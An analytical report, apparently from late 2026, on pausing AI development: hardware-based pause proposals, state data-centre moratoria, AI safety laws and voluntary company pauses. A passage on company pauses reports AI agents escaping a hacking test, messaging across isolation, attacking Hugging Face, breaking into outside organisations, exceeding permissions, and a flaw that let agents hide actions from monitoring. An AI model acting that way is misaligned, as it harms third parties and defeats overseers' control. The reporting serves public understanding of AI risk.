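He accepts that the plan has drawbacks. It would ban training new open models after 2030, and might eventually require a tax on consumer devices. His comparison is good evidence that a government can license factories without spying on everyone, but it does little to show that licensing would stop determined evaders, since plenty of people obtain controlled medicines illegally. Authorities can tolerate that, but even one secret superintelligence might be too dangerous to allow.

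Matthew Barnett and Alexander disagree less than they seem to, because they are discussing pauses of different lengths. Plan A would pause development from 2035 to 2040, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), while Barnett was writing about a halt lasting decades. Inspecting factories and large data centres might be enough for a few years. But if training kept getting cheaper, governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and Barnett's fear would eventually become realistic.

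Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can halt AI development. They point out that the United States already slows down medicines, housing and nuclear power, and that every state requires hairdressers to pass an exam. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they add that governments could probably identify and monitor every relevant facility with little effect on consumer devices. Their examples show that officials can obstruct an industry, sometimes far too much. But those rules still work when some people break them, which might not be true of a ban on superintelligence.

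Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has proposed legal limits on how much computation is used to train a model and how fast it runs. His approach borrows from controls on nuclear material, where inspectors measure a physical quantity. A kilogram of enriched uranium is as dangerous now as it was in 1950, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits.

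The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties don't work, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty. But that treaty mainly restricted countries without the bomb, while an AI pause would require the two leading countries to restrain themselves. A closer precedent is the 1987 missile treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors. The article is more convincing about open models, since Chinese hackers have already used one to break into Taiwanese government websites, and no treaty can recall that model.

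### Chips that can run a model but not train one

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a pause of about ten years that would rely on hardware. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of the authors, described it to Nautilus. It would work roughly like this:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, each on condition that it can check the other's compliance.
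2. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
3. They make inference-only chips instead, which restrict the operations needed for training and could accept only approved models.
4. Governments find and register the existing chips, and inspectors check that nobody is using them for prohibited training.
5. As the new chips become plentiful, governments phase out the old ones.

The article in Mint adds that scientists could still use some training chips at internationally supervised sites, if they declared their work.

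One company already sells something similar. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the Toronto start-up Taalas has built a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into a chip. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for each user, but no independent tests have appeared. The chip is only a first step, because the largest open models have around a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Such a chip also becomes outdated when a better model appears, which is an obvious commercial weakness. A pause would remove that weakness and create an industry with a financial interest in continuing the pause.

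Training efficiency is the most serious problem with the proposal. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many of today's chips a developer would need to match a model that now takes 100,000, given the same training time.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
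|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44,000 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 times | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 1 | less than 1 |

According to the proposal, a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Even at the slowest rate Peter Barnett cites, a ten-year pause would be unenforceable by the end. Developers made those efficiency gains while they had ever more chips for experiments, so progress would probably slow during a pause, as Heninger expected, but it would have to slow a great deal for the pause to remain enforceable. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

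Existing models could also do some of that research, and inference-only chips would be ideal for running them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers scanning all of a model's prompts and outputs to detect forbidden research. The scanning would be the kind of intrusion that thedavidsj objects to, and it would have to cover nearly every relevant group of chips.

Plan A has a different weakness. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if the number of chips keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats needs less and less time to pull ahead. The hardwired pause reduces this danger, because factories would no longer add chips that can train AI. For an AI pause, *AI breakout time* proposes controls similar to those in the old nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

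The plan may also look unfair to China. Fithian finds it reassuring that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, because this makes large-scale cheating difficult. But Chinese officials could conclude that the pause would lock in an American lead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy for this reason. Hatz thinks such comparisons are useful even when the technologies differ, partly because they show which approaches are likely to fail.

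The proposal acknowledges several of these difficulties, including the need for a thorough count of existing chips and the risk that the owners of approved models would become monopolists. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political willingness. The proposal would let governments refuse consent and let people keep the models they already use, which would create two of the conditions that AI now lacks. It assumes the third, that Washington and Beijing both come to see a pause as safer than a race.

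### Asilomar in a commercial industry

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 controlled the experiments that worried them and lost little by waiting. Many AI researchers are worried too, and in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to slow AI down, as Shivam reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

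They did not ask for a pause, and most of them could not have imposed one. An engineer can refuse to work on a model, but the employer can assign someone else. Even a chief executive can slow only one company, and *Who Can Say No?* argues that a company that paused alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. Paul Berg's colleagues wanted to publish before their rivals, but they had no shareholders or commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

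People will also question the motives of any company that calls for a halt. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it raised the idea. Critics accused the Asilomar scientists of protecting themselves from regulation, even though those scientists had much less money at stake. An AI company could answer the suspicion by accepting rules that bind it as tightly as its rivals, with outsiders checking compliance.

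Some methods from 1974 and 1975 would still be useful. The Berg letter named specific experiments and said when scientists would reconsider. At Asilomar, scientists matched precautions to the estimated danger instead of waiting for proof of safety. AI developers could agree in advance on what would trigger a pause and what would end it. Otherwise a short pause might go on indefinitely because, as Matthew Barnett argued, nobody may be able to prove for decades that an advanced model is safe.

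Ending an AI pause would still be harder. Most of the biologists trusted weakened bacteria to limit the harm from an accident, but AI developers have no safeguard that most of them trust.

The years after Asilomar are a better guide to regulating a commercial industry than the conference itself. One team broke the NIH rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made those rules binding on companies without driving them away. But Cambridge had to govern only one city, and a company that disliked the rules could move across the river to Boston without endangering anyone in Cambridge.

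## What have democracies done to slow AI, and has it worked?

By December 2026 several American states had stopped approving large data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their training. Most new AI laws only required companies to disclose more. No one has shown that any of this slowed AI by more than a few weeks, though some of the halts on data centres could last well into 2027.

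### Permission over land and power

Although American companies can train AI models without a licence, they need permits and electricity to open a data centre. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to a year on those that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

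Some New York legislators think Hochul's order is too weak. A stricter bill was on its way to her desk in early December (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). It would make large data centres buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*), and it could affect some existing ones.

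Cities and counties acted before the states did. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August, most states had at least one local government that had moved to pause data center construction. These pauses are usually temporary, partly for legal reasons. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) says that courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent local ban on a lawful use of land. They may also overturn a temporary ban if the council had no power to adopt it or skipped a required step.

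The halt in Texas mattered most, because developers plan to build more there than in any other state. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had said that Texas would be the "epicenter" of AI development. In August 2026 he froze new grid connections for data centres while the grid operator audited the requests. On 21 September he also stopped environmental permits, which extended the halt to projects that planned to generate their own power.

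The permit freeze had gaps. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, cites a report that the state agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects within days of Abbott's letter. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, after eight weeks and before the audit was finished. The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX. The hold on grid connections was still in force in late November.

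Abbott had lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat. She has promised a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for Texans. Veto points would then favour restraint, because the halt would continue if she and the state senate, which Republicans still control, couldn't agree on a law. The regular session ends on 31 May and the next starts in 2029, although Hinojosa could call a special session or lift the halt.

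Other states are moving the same way. Oregon has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centres until July 2027, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. When New Mexico legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect had promised to order one on her first day, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The new supporters include a committee chairman who had backed a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, and Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, worries that some of them want to weaken the rules that follow.

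Announcing a restriction in advance gives developers time to get around it. Arizona's legislature voted to suspend tax breaks for data centres for three years, but a state agency approved 107 applications before the suspension began, according to the attorney general, quoted in Boan's *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*. Developers in Texas now have a similar reason to file for permits before January.

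Norway's grid operator stopped reserving capacity for new data centres on 9 November and will not resume until at least August 2027. Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom* explains that developers had asked for about 34 GW, while the country's total demand peaks at about 25 GW.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt new AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed safeguards. Sanders justified it partly by citing the dangers of AI itself, whereas the state and local halts are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. The bill has not become law, and the president would almost certainly veto it.

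### How much did the halts delay?

Nobody seems to have measured the actual delay, but two research firms have forecast it project by project. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) describe the first count by their firm, SemiAnalysis, in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a later SemiAnalysis count, which found only three projects likely to be late. The forecast in Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) extends further ahead and includes Texas.

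| Forecast | Halts it covers | Capacity delayed | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September | Local halts | 1.5 GW | About 20 GW in the areas affected |
| SemiAnalysis, October | More than 300 local halts, but not the Texas permit freeze | 2.3 GW | About 21 GW in the areas affected |
| Rystad Energy, November | Halts nationwide, if Texas does not pause permits again | About 1 GW | 121 GW expected in 2027–2030 |
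| Rystad Energy, November | A new Texas pause until September 2027 | About 3 GW | The same 121 GW |
| Rystad Energy, November | Pauses that last a year longer | More than 10 GW | The same 121 GW |

Rystad Energy expects the United States to add about 2.5 GW a month, so 3 GW is about five weeks of growth. The longest pause in the table would leave the country with about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects developers to finish most of the delayed projects by the end of 2030. But if Texas agencies took six to eight months to issue approvals after a pause, instead of two, the 3 GW would become about 7.

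Other estimates are much larger. In August, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reported BloombergNEF's warning about a fifth of all planned capacity. After the elections, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counted 158.6 GW in nine states whose governors or governors-elect back a pause. These figures measure how much capacity is exposed to a halt, not how much will be delayed. Many of the projects will never be built anyway. Requests to join the Texas grid total 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and the state's regulator doubts that much of it will materialize. The halts mostly don't affect projects already under construction, and other projects won't need the blocked permit until after the halt ends.

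Ordinary problems are delaying more data centers than politics is. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections, along with local opposition. Developers announced 19% less new capacity in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, before any state had imposed a halt, according to Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1* (2026). As with American reactors, it will be hard to say later how much of any slowdown opponents caused.

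Opposition has stopped some projects entirely. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July a developer abandoned a 2,100-acre plan near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia after protests and lawsuits. Higher costs may also outlast the moratoriums. Virginia will soon require new data centres to sign 14-year electricity contracts and put down up to $1.5 million per megawatt as security, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt campus. Large technology companies can afford that, but a speculative developer without a customer probably can't.

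Even a long delay to a data centre might not delay a new model. The halts apply whether a building's chips will train frontier models or answer customers' questions, and a company short of chips can serve fewer customers and keep training.

### Disclosure, audits and the power to stop a model

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden companies to release a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size.

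New York followed much the same course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned anyone from offering therapy carried out by AI, but the law does not restrict the development of models.

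Federal politicians have tried to override even these modest laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Here the veto points protected the states' rules, because overriding them required a new federal law.

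The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the Act does not require approval before release, and it would not prevent a company from training a model elsewhere and using it there.

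The Union was also postponing its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law took effect a week before the deadline and delayed them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The rules mostly require companies to test and document their systems, so the delay is better evidence of Europe's willingness to regulate than of the pace of AI development.

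Reporting rules may still help others slow AI development. Officials can't react to an incident they never hear about, and a company that has published a safety plan is easier to embarrass or sue when it ignores the plan. But none of the American laws limits training or lets officials refuse permission for a frontier model.

### Companies that paused

The first well-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed, launched his own AI company that July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so this probably reflected OpenAI's own schedule rather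 than the letter. The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for less, since it did not call for a pause.

Companies briefly stopped after their own systems got out of control. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April.

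*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links OpenAI's August slowdown to the escape. OpenAI also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross its own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The slowdown affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards success. Smaller training runs continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

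OpenAI stopped again after 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause was broader but lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Pause | What it covered | How long it lasted | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Yes |
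| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Apparently |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models, and most internal use of them | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |

Anthropic also halted hacking tests that involved outside systems. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Shelving a finished product probably cost the company more than the 11-day pause in training did, since a pause that long would have added less than a tenth to Astra's estimated training time.

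The pauses did some good. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found ways out through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws, warned the makers of the affected software and restarted training without internet access. But OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

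On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them.
2. The companies coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments cooperate on the same problem worldwide.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, inspection. Altman agreed with the general idea and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. None of the companies that agreed had promised a slower pace. That second step is harder, partly because competition law may forbid rivals to agree to hold back a product.

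### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the idea within days. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

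Trump also defended data centres during the election campaign, telling Americans that people who preferred "squalor" should not have one. Soon after the vote, he threatened to penalise American companies that build them abroad, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Although he does not aim to strengthen the state halts, such penalties would do so by discouraging companies from moving blocked projects abroad.

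China has not offered to slow down either. In September it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which is useful but does not limit AI training in either country. A 2025 Chinese government plan sets targets for the uptake of AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

China comes closer than the United States to requiring permission. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules mostly concern political content, and regulators had cleared hundreds of services by 2025. The authority that issues the permits wants the technology to succeed, as with French reactors.

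### Do voters care?

Many voters care at least about data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in an NBC News exit poll in November, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Three-quarters would oppose one in their community. In mid-year polls, opposition was as high as seven in ten, nearly double the level a year earlier (Industrial Info, 2026).

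Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures that Talking Points Memo counted as limits on data centres. At least one of these, in Kansas, was about battery storage, so the true number is a little lower. The Democrats took both houses of Congress, but voters worried more about the economy, petrol prices and corruption than about data centres. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) therefore goes too far in reading the results as a rejection of data centres and the companies behind them. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports that most Republican voters also opposed a data centre nearby, but Republican voters still mostly voted Republican.

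It is less clear that people want to slow AI itself. In the August survey described by Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) likewise reports growing concern about AI's effects on the environment. But the CBS exit poll found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these were the voters who opposed data centres. Some people who are worried about AI may complain about water because a town council can do something about it.

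### Was the summer a warning event?

The July attack on Hugging Face had the effect of a warning event within the AI industry. Within weeks, OpenAI paused twice, Anthropic changed its testing, and executives of rival companies talked publicly about a slower pace.

The attack disclosed by Hugging Face did not cause the backlash against data centres, which had started earlier. Hochul signed her order two days before the disclosure, when opposition was already close to its peak in the polls. The timing fits Abbott's freeze better, but he cited strain on the grid and was facing an election.

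The attack did not produce a binding rule in Washington either. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators could stop licensing reactors, but in 2026 no American official had a license or similar approval to withhold from OpenAI. The attack injured nobody and left no ruined building for people to see, which may be why it troubled specialists more than voters.

### The four questions, for an unfinished case

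AI is plainly feasible and companies badly want it, which makes it a harder test than cloning was.

Concern about harm caused most of the restraints, but states and companies were concerned about different harms. The states acted mainly over utility bills, water and noise. A developer can meet those objections by paying for its own power and cooling, but that would not make the models less dangerous. The companies acted because of the dangers of the models themselves, and their pauses were the shortest.

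The state halts bind developers who want to build, including some of the richest companies in the world. Each company pause applied only to the company that chose it, and the voluntary accord is not binding.

The longest halt already in force, New York's, is due to last a year. Leakage within the United States is easy to foresee because Virginia, Pennsylvania and Indiana have no statewide pause. Those three and Arizona, where Democrats now want one, lead a group of states that hold about half of the not-yet-started capacity that Rystad Energy expects developers to build.
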